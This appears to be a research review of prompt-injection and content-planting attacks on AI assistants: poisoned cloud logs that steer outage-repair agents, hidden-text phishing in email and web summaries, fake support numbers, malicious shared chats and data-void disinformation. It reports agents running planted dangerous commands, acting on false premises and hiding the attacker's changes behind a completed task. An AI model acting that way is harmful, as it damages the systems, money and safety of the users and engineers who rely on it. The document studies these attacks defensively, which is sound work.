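In April 2026, independent researcher Harsh Shah compared a wider range of models in *LogJack*. He wrote 32 attack texts and placed them in five kinds of cloud record, including error reports and software build output. He added ten harmless records for comparison. He tested each of the eight models five times on each attack text, for 160 trials per model. The models could read the records and issue commands, but Shah's test program intercepted every risky command before it ran.

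The main instructions allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems. Under a second version, the model was to report its findings and not make repairs. Shah counted exact execution only when the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. He also counted trials in which the model issued any dangerous command, and trials in which it detected the planted text.

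| Model | Planted command, allowed to act | Planted command, told not to act | Any dangerous command, allowed to act | Detected the attack, allowed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next (Alibaba) | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 10% |
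| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 72% |

GPT-4o's figure was 96% in the first study and 52.5% in the second. Shah's test was stricter because a repair with the same effect but different wording did not count as exact execution. His collection also included crude texts that models reject easily, and he did not create an outage to match each false explanation. But he placed the texts in the records himself, so his figures don't reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to get them there.

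Citing official procedure made a large difference in one comparison. GPT-4o resisted a crude text in all five trials but followed a text that cited an invented procedure number in all five. The invented number made the text seem as authoritative as a runbook. Devstral 2 justified running a planted command by saying, "The resolution is documented in the logs".

Telling the models not to act reduced exact execution of the planted command to below 2% of trials for seven of the eight, but Llama still issued it in 30%. The instruction also stopped every model from issuing dangerous commands after reading harmless records, which Llama did 44% of the time without it.

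But a model that only reports can still recommend the planted command, and Shah did not count recommendations. The low rates in the second column therefore show that the models mostly obeyed an order to leave the system alone, but not whether their reports were safe to follow. Pandey and Bhujang point out that corrupted output can mislead an analyst even when the assistant has no tools.

Commercial detectors, which scan text for planted instructions, caught almost none of the texts in either study. Microsoft's detector flagged one of Shah's 32 texts and none of Pasquini and colleagues', and Google's flagged none of Shah's. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter, AIOpsShield, that stopped all their attacks by replacing outsiders' text before the agent read it.

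### Why recognising an attack was not enough

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, and it detected the attack in 72% of trials. But it issued other dangerous commands in 19% of them. Shah found that the model came up with these commands itself while trying to investigate or repair the reported problem.

One likely explanation is that planted text contains a false description of the system as well as a command. For example, the attacker might write in a record that a program has lost a permission and that a particular command will restore it. A model can reject the command as suspicious but still accept that the permission is missing and restore it another way, changing the system to fix a fault the attacker invented.

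Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted texts probably caused the 19%. Claude Opus 4.6, however, issued dangerous commands in 16% of attack trials and 18% of harmless ones, so its riskier behaviour may have been mostly unrelated to the planted texts.

These figures are rough. Shah's program classified commands by matching patterns, so it may have marked some reasonable administrative steps as dangerous. It also ended a trial at the first such command, before the model could correct itself.

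Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in a more unusual way. In one case it recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed an address that the command would have sent data to, but still issued the rest, which changed a setting in a live system. Because the agent appears to have caught the attack, a reviewer might feel reassured and check the remaining part less closely.

An agent can also follow an attacker's instructions and still finish the user's task. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents in general, OpenAI's GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as preparation for the user's task and followed them before finishing it. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. In an outage, the engineer might see the service recover and have no reason to check what else the agent had changed.

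### Later models and later tests

All the models in the two outage studies now have successors, and newer tests conflict on how much has improved. The clearest example is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never ran a planted command in Shah's trials. Four months later, Tenet Security's GhostJacking attack worked against it nine times out of ten in Claude Code.

The attackers' persistence probably explains much of the difference. Shah wrote his texts in advance and used the same ones for every model. According to SecurityWeek, Tenet had a second AI agent revise its text after each refusal until the target complied. Claude Code's instructions and tools also differ from those in Shah's test program. A score of 0% on a fixed set of texts is therefore weak evidence of how a product would fare against an attacker who can practise on it.

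In one of Tenet's demonstrations, the false report in Datadog posed as an "urgent diagnostic" alert, which closely resembles an attacker-made outage. The earlier version of Tenet's Sentry attack succeeded 85% of the time against the programming agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking* (2026). Tenet's explanation, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, is that the planted commands look just like Sentry's own repair guidance and the agent cannot verify that a real crash produced the report.

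Broader benchmarks report much lower rates. In *INFUSE*, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Newer models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on why a plausible false cause works. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, tested five models from 2025 and 2026 in 90 cases, including tasks for an agent that maintains shared software. Each case had one harmful outcome, which the attacker could argue for in up to six ways. In a refund dispute, for example, the attacker could demand a larger refund outright, invent a rule that requires it, claim that the system can't process a smaller one, or state that the larger amount is already authorised. On average, false claims about rules,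 available options and the current situation worked more often than direct demands.

Overall, only about 17% of the attacks succeeded without a defence. This is far below Pasquini and colleagues' 90%, perhaps because the user in Zhang and colleagues' cases always named the record that settled the question, such as the platform's own order record for the refund. An engineer in an outage can't name such a record, because she is asking the agent to find the correct cause.

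Under one definition, which is still useful in an outage, planted text is an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, a failed request is good evidence of what a visitor sent, but the visitor has no authority over which version of a program the company should install. So a repair suggested in a visitor's text is suspect, however sensible it sounds.

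Attackers can also invent the authority for a change. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage computer networks by planting text in tickets, alerts and logs. Some of the planted text included false claims that a manager had already approved a change, or that an emergency overrode the usual approval. Without defences, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. The three models were small and old, so the figure probably overstates the danger to a company using a current model. The false emergency claim matters beyond these models, because many companies do relax their approval rules when a service is down.

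Comparing percentages across these studies is risky because small choices in scoring can change them greatly. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of how the agent used it. The success rate was 21.7%, but it fell to 1.2% when the researchers scored the same runs by whether the agent did what the attacker asked with the tool. After the researchers corrected all four defects they found, a model with a reported rate of 62.8% scored zero. Pasquini and colleagues' measure is less exposed to this problem because they compared the content of the proposed repair with the attacker's aim.

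### The engineer who approves the repair

Neither outage study had a person review the agent's proposal. Their results show that a reviewer might see a real alert, real errors, accurate system details and a familiar kind of repair. We don't know how often reviewers would approve such a proposal.

A human reviewer has some advantages over the agent. She may know that nobody has changed the web server for months, so it is unlikely to have caused errors that began ten minutes ago. She may know where the company gets its software and refuse any other source. She can also open the website to check whether it works. In Pasquini and colleagues' trials, the applications were working properly, and the errors came largely from requests for pages or users that did not exist. A reviewer who tried to log in or place an order might well have found nothing wrong, and then asked who was making the failed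 requests.

The original log entry would also help her, because repair advice in a username field is suspicious. But she sees the entry only if she opens the log. The agent's report presents the same advice in clean prose, as the result of an investigation.

Security analysts seem to question a proposed action more than a reassurance, but this tendency offers limited protection during an outage. Those analysts could usually close a ticket and do nothing. An engineer whose service appears to be down is under pressure to act, so she may be more likely to accept the action the agent proposes.

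Returning to an earlier version, the attacker's proposed repair that worked best on the agents, might also be the easiest for an engineer to approve. Engineers often undo a recent update during an outage because it is quick and reversible. Even without understanding the diagnosis, an engineer can check which version the assistant proposes. An ordinary rollback restores the version the company ran before the trouble started, while the attacker wants one with known security flaws, which the company may have abandoned years ago or never used.

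The attacker's requests caused the errors, so the errors end when he stops sending them, whatever the engineer has installed. Recovery after the repair therefore would not prove that the diagnosis was right.

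## How do scammers reach people who ask an assistant for urgent help?

A person who has lost access to a bank account or missed a flight connection usually wants a phone number or a login page. A traveller can't tell a real support number from a false one by looking at it, whereas an engineer can compare a proposed repair with what she knows about her own systems. If the traveller calls the false number, the scammer who answers can do the rest of the persuading. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says travel is a common source of such fraud because passengers are scrambling to deal with missed connections and cancelled flights.

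False advice reaches the public by four main routes:

| Route | What the person wants | What the attacker prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email or web page | A summary | An instruction to the assistant |
| Planted web content | A phone number or login page | False pages and posts |
| Shared chat | Help, through a search engine | A finished conversation with an assistant |
| False reassurance | A second opinion on something suspicious | The scam itself, but nothing aimed at the assistant |

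### Hidden text in emails and web pages

In July 2025, a security researcher showed that an email could make Gemini, Google's assistant, give the recipient a false security warning. Figueroa (2025) described the demonstration in *Phishing For Gemini*, written for 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of flaws in AI models. The email contained an instruction in invisible text. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini followed the instruction and ended its summary with a warning that someone had compromised the recipient's Gmail password. The warning included a phone number to call.

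The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter would find only harmless prose. Checking the original message would not help the recipient much either, because she would see an ordinary email with no warning in it and might reasonably conclude that Google had detected the problem itself. An analyst who opens a poisoned log entry, by contrast, can see the attacker's text.

She also had no emergency until she read the summary. The attacker invented it, much as an attacker can fake an outage by sending requests that fail.

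Figueroa names no victims and gives no success rate. He rates the risk as moderate because an attacker can email many people, but each recipient must ask for a summary and act on it. Google had already introduced protections after researchers reported similar attacks in 2024, but Figueroa found that the technique still worked. He recommended removing invisible text before the model reads an email and checking summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language. Google's repair to Gemini Cloud Assist, which stopped showing links in log summaries, would not have prevented this attack because a phone number works in plain text.

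A web page can carry the same kind of instruction. The security company Permiso demonstrated this with ChatGPT in its original disclosure, *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026. Its researchers added text to a software project's introductory page, opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option that asks ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen. The method also worked on an ordinary web page about Kosovo that the researchers hosted.

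In another version, the notice contained a QR code. Browsers and password managers can warn a user about a suspicious link on her computer, but scanning the code opens the site on her phone, where those protections may be missing. ChatGPT also loaded outside images automatically, so the owner of the image server could see when someone had summarised the page and from which internet address. This could help a scammer time a follow-up message.

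ChatGPhish was also a demonstration with an invented emergency, and the researchers played the user. Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May. Reviewers first classified this report as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier one, which suggests that OpenAI already knew about the problem from someone else. Permiso followed up on 7 May and published three weeks later. Its timeline gives no sign that OpenAI changed anything in response, and eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded from it that OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem.

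Andi Ahmeti, a threat researcher at Permiso, thinks companies should focus on how they display outside material, because attackers will always find some text that gets past the model. In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, he proposes that links from a summarised page should look different from the assistant's own, and that the program should not load outside images automatically. These changes would considerably weaken the ChatGPhish notice but would do less against the Gemini warning, which had no link or image.

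Companies also disagree about whether such behaviour is a flaw. The security company Cato Networks found a related technique, HashJack, which hides an attacker's text in the link to a genuine page. An assistant built into the browser can then show the user false instructions while she is on a site she trusts. Microsoft and Perplexity changed their browsers in response. According to a report in The Register, quoted in Belshaw's *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon*, Google rated the problem low severity and declined to fix it, calling the behaviour intended.

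### False support numbers

Scammers plant a false support number by publishing it in enough places that assistants give it as the right one. They used the same method on people using ordinary search engines long before. NPR (2017) called a fake Facebook support line, and Ovide (2024), in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found apparent impostors of Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in Google's results. Google now often places an AI Overview, an answer generated by a language model, above those results.

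In 2025, Alex Rivlin, the head of a Las Vegas property business, was about to leave for Europe and still had to arrange transport to his cruise ship. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's number in the cruise line's app, so he called one from an AI Overview. The representative who answered knew what the shuttles in Venice cost and where they picked up passengers. He had explanations ready when Rivlin questioned some of the fees, and he offered to waive the shuttle charge. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details.

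An unfamiliar company name on the payment made him suspicious, and two more false charges appeared the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed, as he told The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025). The fraud was real, though it apparently caused no lasting loss. The task was urgent because he had left it late, but he still had time to ask questions. The answers persuaded him because the impostor knew the pick-up points in Venice, as an employee would. Outage agents similarly made planted diagnoses more convincing by adding correct details about the company's systems.

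The claim that the number came from an AI Overview rests on Rivlin's account, but the newspaper found good support for it. Its reporter and a search analyst, Mike Blumenthal, found that both Google and ChatGPT also gave this number for the customer service lines of other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess.

Google said it had "taken action" on several of the false numbers and was working on broader improvements for "rarer queries like these". Earlier that year, Google (2025) had reported that new AI-based systems had "vastly improved" its defences against scams in search results. OpenAI said that many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to be gone, but that its information could take time to update. An assistant can therefore keep giving out a false number after the page it came from is gone.

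Blumenthal and Lily Ray, who works on search strategy at a marketing firm, argued that Google should take phone numbers only from the databases of vetted business information it already has. Ray also thought Google should not show AI Overviews for such searches.

Other travellers have described similar experiences, though the evidence is thinner. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) collected posts from Reddit. One user searched for how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines ticket and got the number of scammers who reportedly tried to charge callers hundreds of dollars for the correction. Another got a false number for British Airways, which Google corrected within three months of his report. A third said that an AI Overview was sending one company's customers to an unrelated business. That error seems to have been accidental,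 and the unrelated business had no use for the calls.

### How the numbers get into the answers

*SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (July 2025), from the security company ZeroFox, reported that scammers had planted false support numbers in documents on American government and university websites, including the University of Texas's. They worded the pages as questions a customer might ask and put matching text on sites where anyone can post, such as the book-review site Goodreads. Several respectable sites then appear to an assistant to agree on the number.

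In December 2025, Aurascape, which sells products that monitor companies' use of AI, announced that its researchers had found what they believed was the first real campaign of this kind. That claim is doubtful, because ZeroFox had described much the same method five months earlier. In Aurascape's tests, an assistant that was asked for the official Emirates reservations number gave the number of a scam call centre and labelled it as the official hotline. It gave the same number for booking a British Airways flight. Google's AI Overviews returned several false Emirates numbers with instructions for booking. Aurascape named no victims, so its report shows what the assistants would have told a traveller, but not whether anyone paid.

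In other tests, the assistants gave the correct airline number even though some of the pages they consulted contained false ones. Aurascape takes this as a sign that more false numbers will soon appear in answers. These results could equally mean that the assistants chose correctly between good and bad sources.

Gizmodo tried to reproduce the results and could not. By then Perplexity, which had given Aurascape a false Emirates number, declined to give any number. It warned that many of the numbers online belonged to third parties and sent the user to the airline's own website. This protects travellers and adds one step, provided that the airline's number is easy to find there. Rivlin had turned to Google because he couldn't find Royal Caribbean's number in its app, although the company says the app shows it.

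A notice from the University of Yamanashi in Japan, *生成AIを悪用した偽サポート電話番号に注意!* (2026) ("Beware of fake support numbers that exploit generative AI"), warns that people are easier to deceive when they are rushed or flustered, and gives the example of someone who suddenly has to cancel a flight. The notice relies on Aurascape's report, which did not test that claim.

### False login pages

A person who can't get into an account may ask for the login page instead of a phone number. In an example from Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025), the user asked Perplexity for Wells Fargo's login page because a bookmark had stopped working. The first link in the answer led to an imitation of the bank's site on Google's free web-hosting service, and the real site appeared further down.

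Netcraft, which sells services that find and remove such imitations, ran a larger test for *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and shops. Of the 2,905 answers, 1.7% contained a malicious link. In one, the first link Copilot gave was to another fake Wells Fargo login page. No customers were involved, and most of the questions were routine ones about how to reach an account.

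The average answer contained about seven links, so a user who received a malicious link might still have picked a safe one. But someone in a hurry will probably click the first link, in which case the malicious link's position matters more than how many safe links accompany it.

Netcraft's earlier research, in 2025, found that 34% of the websites in the assistants' answers did not belong to the company the user had asked about, mainly because the models had made up addresses that nobody was using. By 2026, the wrong links led to working sites run by attackers. The fall from 34% to 1.7% does not show that the assistants improved, because the first figure counts every site outside the company's control and the second counts only answers with a malicious link.

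Attackers can also register a web address that assistants have made up and wait for assistants to send people there. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "phantom squatting". Its researchers looked for false addresses that models were likely to produce and, in some cases, identified one 18 to 51 days before an attacker registered it.

### Chats prepared in advance

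A scammer can also publish a conversation with an assistant for people to find. On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated a password-stealing program on a customer's Mac. Its report, *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, traces the infection to a Google search for how to clear disk space. Links to two conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with xAI's Grok, appeared near the top of the results. Both conversations were on the assistants' genuine websites, which let users share chats by link.

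An attacker had prepared both conversations. They looked like ordinary technical help from an assistant, with numbered steps and assurances that the procedure would not touch personal data. One step was a command that installed the malicious program. The customer read the ChatGPT conversation, saw nothing wrong and ran the command. The program then asked for the Mac's password, used it to take full control of the computer, and set itself to restart whenever someone shut it down. It was built to collect saved passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Huntress describes a real password theft but doesn't report that the customer lost money.

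The victim in Huntress' case wanted to free up disk space, which was not an emergency, and had time to read the whole conversation. The case is therefore not evidence about the effects of time pressure. It does show that careful reading may not be enough, because the harmful step looked like ordinary maintenance.

The victim also never asked ChatGPT anything, which improves the attacker's odds. An attacker who publishes a chat can start over as often as he likes and share only the version he wants, so even an assistant that refuses 99 times in 100 doesn't protect someone who reads the hundredth conversation. An attacker who plants text in a log or on a web page has less control, because the assistant may ignore the text and he usually can't see what happens. Jonathan Semon, one of the Huntress analysts, thought the attacker might also have used the assistants' display features to make outside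 text look like part of the answer.

Huntress attributes the links' high position to manipulated search rankings. But Semon said in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* that the customer had clicked a sponsored result, and Google said it had suspended the advertising accounts behind the campaign. Paid placement would explain why the links appeared above the ordinary results. OpenAI did not respond to IT Brew's questions, and xAI's reply did not address them. Semon suggested that the companies add a notice to shared conversations warning readers not to run commands or download anything.

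Suspending those accounts did not stop attackers from reaching people this way. By October 2026, Huntress had found attackers using Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users can make and publish. The attackers named theirs "Plus 5.6" so it would sound like an official model. The News International's *Report reveals fake ChatGPT model hiding malware* (2026) says people could reach it through a sponsored Google link for "ChatGPT". The bot sent users to a fake security check that tricked them into running a harmful command on Windows. The resulting malware could access their files, screen, webcam and microphone, according to Keverenge's *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (2026).

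For the disk-space chats, the attackers had to guess what people would search for, but anyone trying to open ChatGPT could end up at "Plus 5.6", whatever their problem. That would include someone in a real emergency, although neither account describes one.

### False reassurance

People who suspect a scam sometimes ask an assistant for a second opinion. In 2024, Dave Gaudreau, a former member of Manitoba's provincial legislature, wanted to move his Facebook app to a new phone and found a support number online. He worried that it might be fake, so he asked Meta AI in Facebook's Messenger. It replied that the number was a legitimate Facebook support line and that Meta listed it as a contact, although Meta offers its users no telephone support.

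Gaudreau called, and the man who answered got him to install another app. The scammers then used his PayPal account to buy a $500 Apple gift card and tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card. His bank blocked the Bitcoin purchase, his wife became suspicious, and he ended the call. PayPal refunded the $500, according to heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*, which draws on the Canadian broadcaster CBC. His original problem was not urgent. Meta told CBC that it could not verify the false answer and was constantly working to improve the assistant, but it announced no specific change.

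Scammers had put the number online, but there is no evidence that their text caused Meta AI's answer. In *Man caught in scam*, the programmer Willison (2024) calls the answer "a total hallucination", meaning that the model made it up. This is more likely, because Gaudreau's question already contained the number and the suggestion that it might belong to Facebook, so the model only had to confirm it. Planted pages are still a possible cause, since fake Facebook support numbers had circulated for years. Asking Meta AI about a random number would have helped to settle the question. If it had confirmed that number too, the scammers' pages would have been an unlikely cause.

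Google's AI gave similar reassurance about an email in July 2025. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes the case. The email warned the writer's partner that malicious software called FluBot had infected her Android phone. The writer searched for the sender's address, expecting to find warnings from earlier victims. Google's AI Overview instead described the address as a legitimate source of Google security alerts and advised him to take appropriate action.

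He began to panic, because the obvious action was to install the software the email offered. But he knew AI Overviews had a reputation for mistakes, so he wrote to Google's press office, which quickly confirmed that the address had nothing to do with the company. The couple lost nothing, but he points out that few people could have made the same check. Here too, there is no evidence that scammers planted the answer. Google said that most AI Overviews are helpful, and that when the system misreads web content or misses context, it uses those cases to improve the system.

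Both men followed fraud advice by pausing and consulting a source other than the person who had contacted them or the page where they had found the number. Scammers didn't need to control that source because it was already wrong. Someone who has just been told that something is safe also has little reason to keep checking.

Consumer NZ argues that companies should be held responsible for such mistakes. It cites a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false promise of a discount and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Like the discount promise, the two reassurances concerned the companies' own operations. Meta knew whether it ran a telephone line, and Google knew which addresses it sent alerts from.

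## Can planted content steer assistants during wars and disasters?

After an earthquake or an attack, people start asking what happened and what to do before anyone has published a reliable answer. Researchers call this a data void, a topic on which a search finds few or no trustworthy pages. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. False claims blaming left-wing groups went online before any official account, and people who searched for the town's name found them. A search engine displays the odd mix of obscure sites, which may make readers suspicious, while an assistant turns the same pages into a few fluent sentences. About 10% of Americans now get news from assistants at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026).

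### One page can be enough

Guerra and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could fill a void in online information. They invented 56 harmless claims and published one web page for each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The relevant page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. Of the answers that used a page's content, only 27% carried any warning. Sceptical questions got a warning 41% of the time and neutral ones 16%.

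Claims about recent events worked best, such as the claim that the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. The odds that a page making such a claim appeared were about 3.6 times the average for all types of claim. This may be because search systems favour new pages, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the first hours of a crisis. The researchers collected the answers 25 days after publishing the pages, and AI companies' crawlers took ten days to find even the best-placed ones. Pages on obscure new sites never appeared. The events were mostly exhibitions and conferences. Every question already contained the invented claim, as if someone had told the user about it. Only one claim was attached to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, and it appeared in one of nine answers.

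An attacker who sets up a new website after an earthquake probably has too little time to reach assistants through it. A publisher whose sites search engines already crawl has a head start. So does anyone who posts on a social network with its own assistant, because users can ask that assistant about the post directly.

### Grok during breaking events

Users of X can call on its assistant, Grok, by tagging it under a post. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers nearly 130,000 posts that Grok made between 12 and 15 June 2025 about the conflict. Almost half dealt with misinformation and whether something was true.

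An AI-generated video that supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport wrecked reached 6.8 million views. The man who uploaded it challenged people to check it with Grok, but Grok contradicted him when he tried it himself. Users then tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 replies, some of which contradicted each other within the same minute. Before X displayed a community note, a correction written by users, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Afterward, Grok cited the note 67 times when rejecting the video, but some replies still called the footage real.

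As with the suspected scams, people who asked an assistant to check the video could get false confirmation, even though nobody is known to have made it with Grok in mind.

These errors occurred despite extensive news coverage of the war. When Grok accepted another fake video, of collapsing buildings, it relied on genuine reports of strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports made the video plausible, but none of them was about the video. A data void can therefore exist around a single video even when the event itself is widely reported. Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

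Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has asked assistants about claims just before publishing its own articles on them, when reliable pages are scarcest. In five months it identified 39 major errors, including pictures and footage that assistants wrongly placed in Iran or Israel. Some assistants gave correct answers days later, often citing the new articles, while others kept giving the wrong answer. The count doesn't show how often assistants make such errors, but the later corrections are good evidence that a lack of reliable pages caused some of them.

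Grok's record in the 2026 war was also mixed. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes replies that missed manipulated material and others that were correct and cited professional fact-checkers. ASL19 studied replies that mentioned its own Persian-language service, Factnameh, so its sample probably favours cases where a fact-check already existed.

Assistants also make such mistakes without planted content. After the December 2025 shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, Grok misidentified people and invented details of the attack, according to OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2025), a summary marked as AI-generated.

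### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant content for assistants is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. It grew from about 150 sites in early 2025 to nearly 300 a year later. It published 6.3 million articles in 2025, according to *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

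NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that ten assistants repeated the network's false claims in 34% of 450 responses. Hardly anyone reads the network directly. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, which is part of why NewsGuard believes the network is aimed at machines. NewsGuard called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that they enter a model's training data or its search results. Only the search results can matter in the first hours of a crisis, because training a new model takes much longer.

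A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a smaller test and reached a different conclusion. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025, repeating them from two countries to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used the site to support a false claim.

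All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites responded to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. No answer to a broad question, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, cited one. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to both kinds of question. They conclude that the assistants cited Pravda because they found few other sources.

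This is good evidence that the network has little influence on well-covered topics, but weaker evidence against deliberate planting. Even if many articles were written for assistants, they would have to compete with years of news coverage on whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine. They would succeed mainly where there was little other coverage, which is the pattern the researchers found. The researchers accept that a campaign could target particular data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does so, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

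The two groups' figures are also closer than they look. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of the 450 responses, or 12%, linked to a false Pravda story, compared with 8% in the later test that cited any Pravda site. At least 95 of the 151 responses that repeated a false claim had no such link, although two of the ten assistants never cite sources. NewsGuard's 34% is therefore the share of responses that repeated a claim Pravda had spread, and the assistants could have found many of those claims elsewhere.

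The search engine an assistant uses may also matter. Copilot, which uses Microsoft's Bing, produced 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none.

Later evidence gives each side some support. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examined about 28,700 sources that four assistants cited, most of them highly credible. It found around 130 disinformation sources cited on Russia and Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. In April 2026, Marchl and colleagues found that Claude cited Pravda sites to support false claims, which it had done only twice in seven earlier audits. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a group that audits algorithms, suggested to them that this happens because articles exposing the Pravda network include links to its sites, which may lead search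 engines to rank those sites higher.

For someone caught in a crisis, the publisher's motive matters less than how many reliable pages exist on their question. The broad questions in the April 2025 test were safe because journalists had covered those topics for years. In the first hours after an attack, even a broad question like "who did this?" may be as poorly covered as the one about Armenian laboratories. None of these tests measured what an established propaganda network can achieve in those hours.

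### How the questions change the rate

Published error rates range from 5% to more than 50%, and much of the variation comes from what the testers asked. NewsGuard usually tests each false claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request for help spreading the claim, in which the tester poses as a propagandist. People in an emergency may well ask either of the first two, but the third is mostly irrelevant to them.

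The wording of a question could strongly affect how assistants handle a false claim. NewsGuard asked ten assistants why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six repeated the claim as fact, although the app had never been available in Ukraine. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, no answer cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). The wording may not explain the whole difference, since the two tests counted different things and NewsGuard had publicised the correction in between.

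Results also depend on how answers are scored. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim, and they criticised NewsGuard for grouping claims the assistants repeated with claims they flagged. The caveat's prominence probably matters to a hurried reader. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI presented a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real and expressed doubt only in its sixth paragraph, even though NewsGuard had published a correction of the same claim two months earlier.

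NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) revisited Pravda's claims in May 2025. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports another NewsGuard audit, which tested the French company Mistral's assistant on the 2026 war.

| Audit | Assistants | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten | 15 claims, asked in all three ways | 34% repeated the claim, 18% gave no verdict |
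| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four | 13 yes-or-no questions | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | Ten | Claims spread by Pravda | 24% repeated the claim or gave no verdict |
| The Decoder, April 2026 | Le Chat | Ten claims about the Iran war, asked in all three ways | 50% repeated the claim in English, 57% in French |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude | 20 pro-Russian and pro-Iranian claims, neutral and leading questions | 7 of 40 answers repeated the claim |
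| NPR, July 2026 | Six | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, neutral and leading questions | About 25% did not clearly debunk the claim |

Requests from a propagandist do not always make an assistant more likely to repeat false claims. Claude did so in only two of 20 such requests, a lower share than for ordinary questions. With samples this small, a few different answers would change the comparison.

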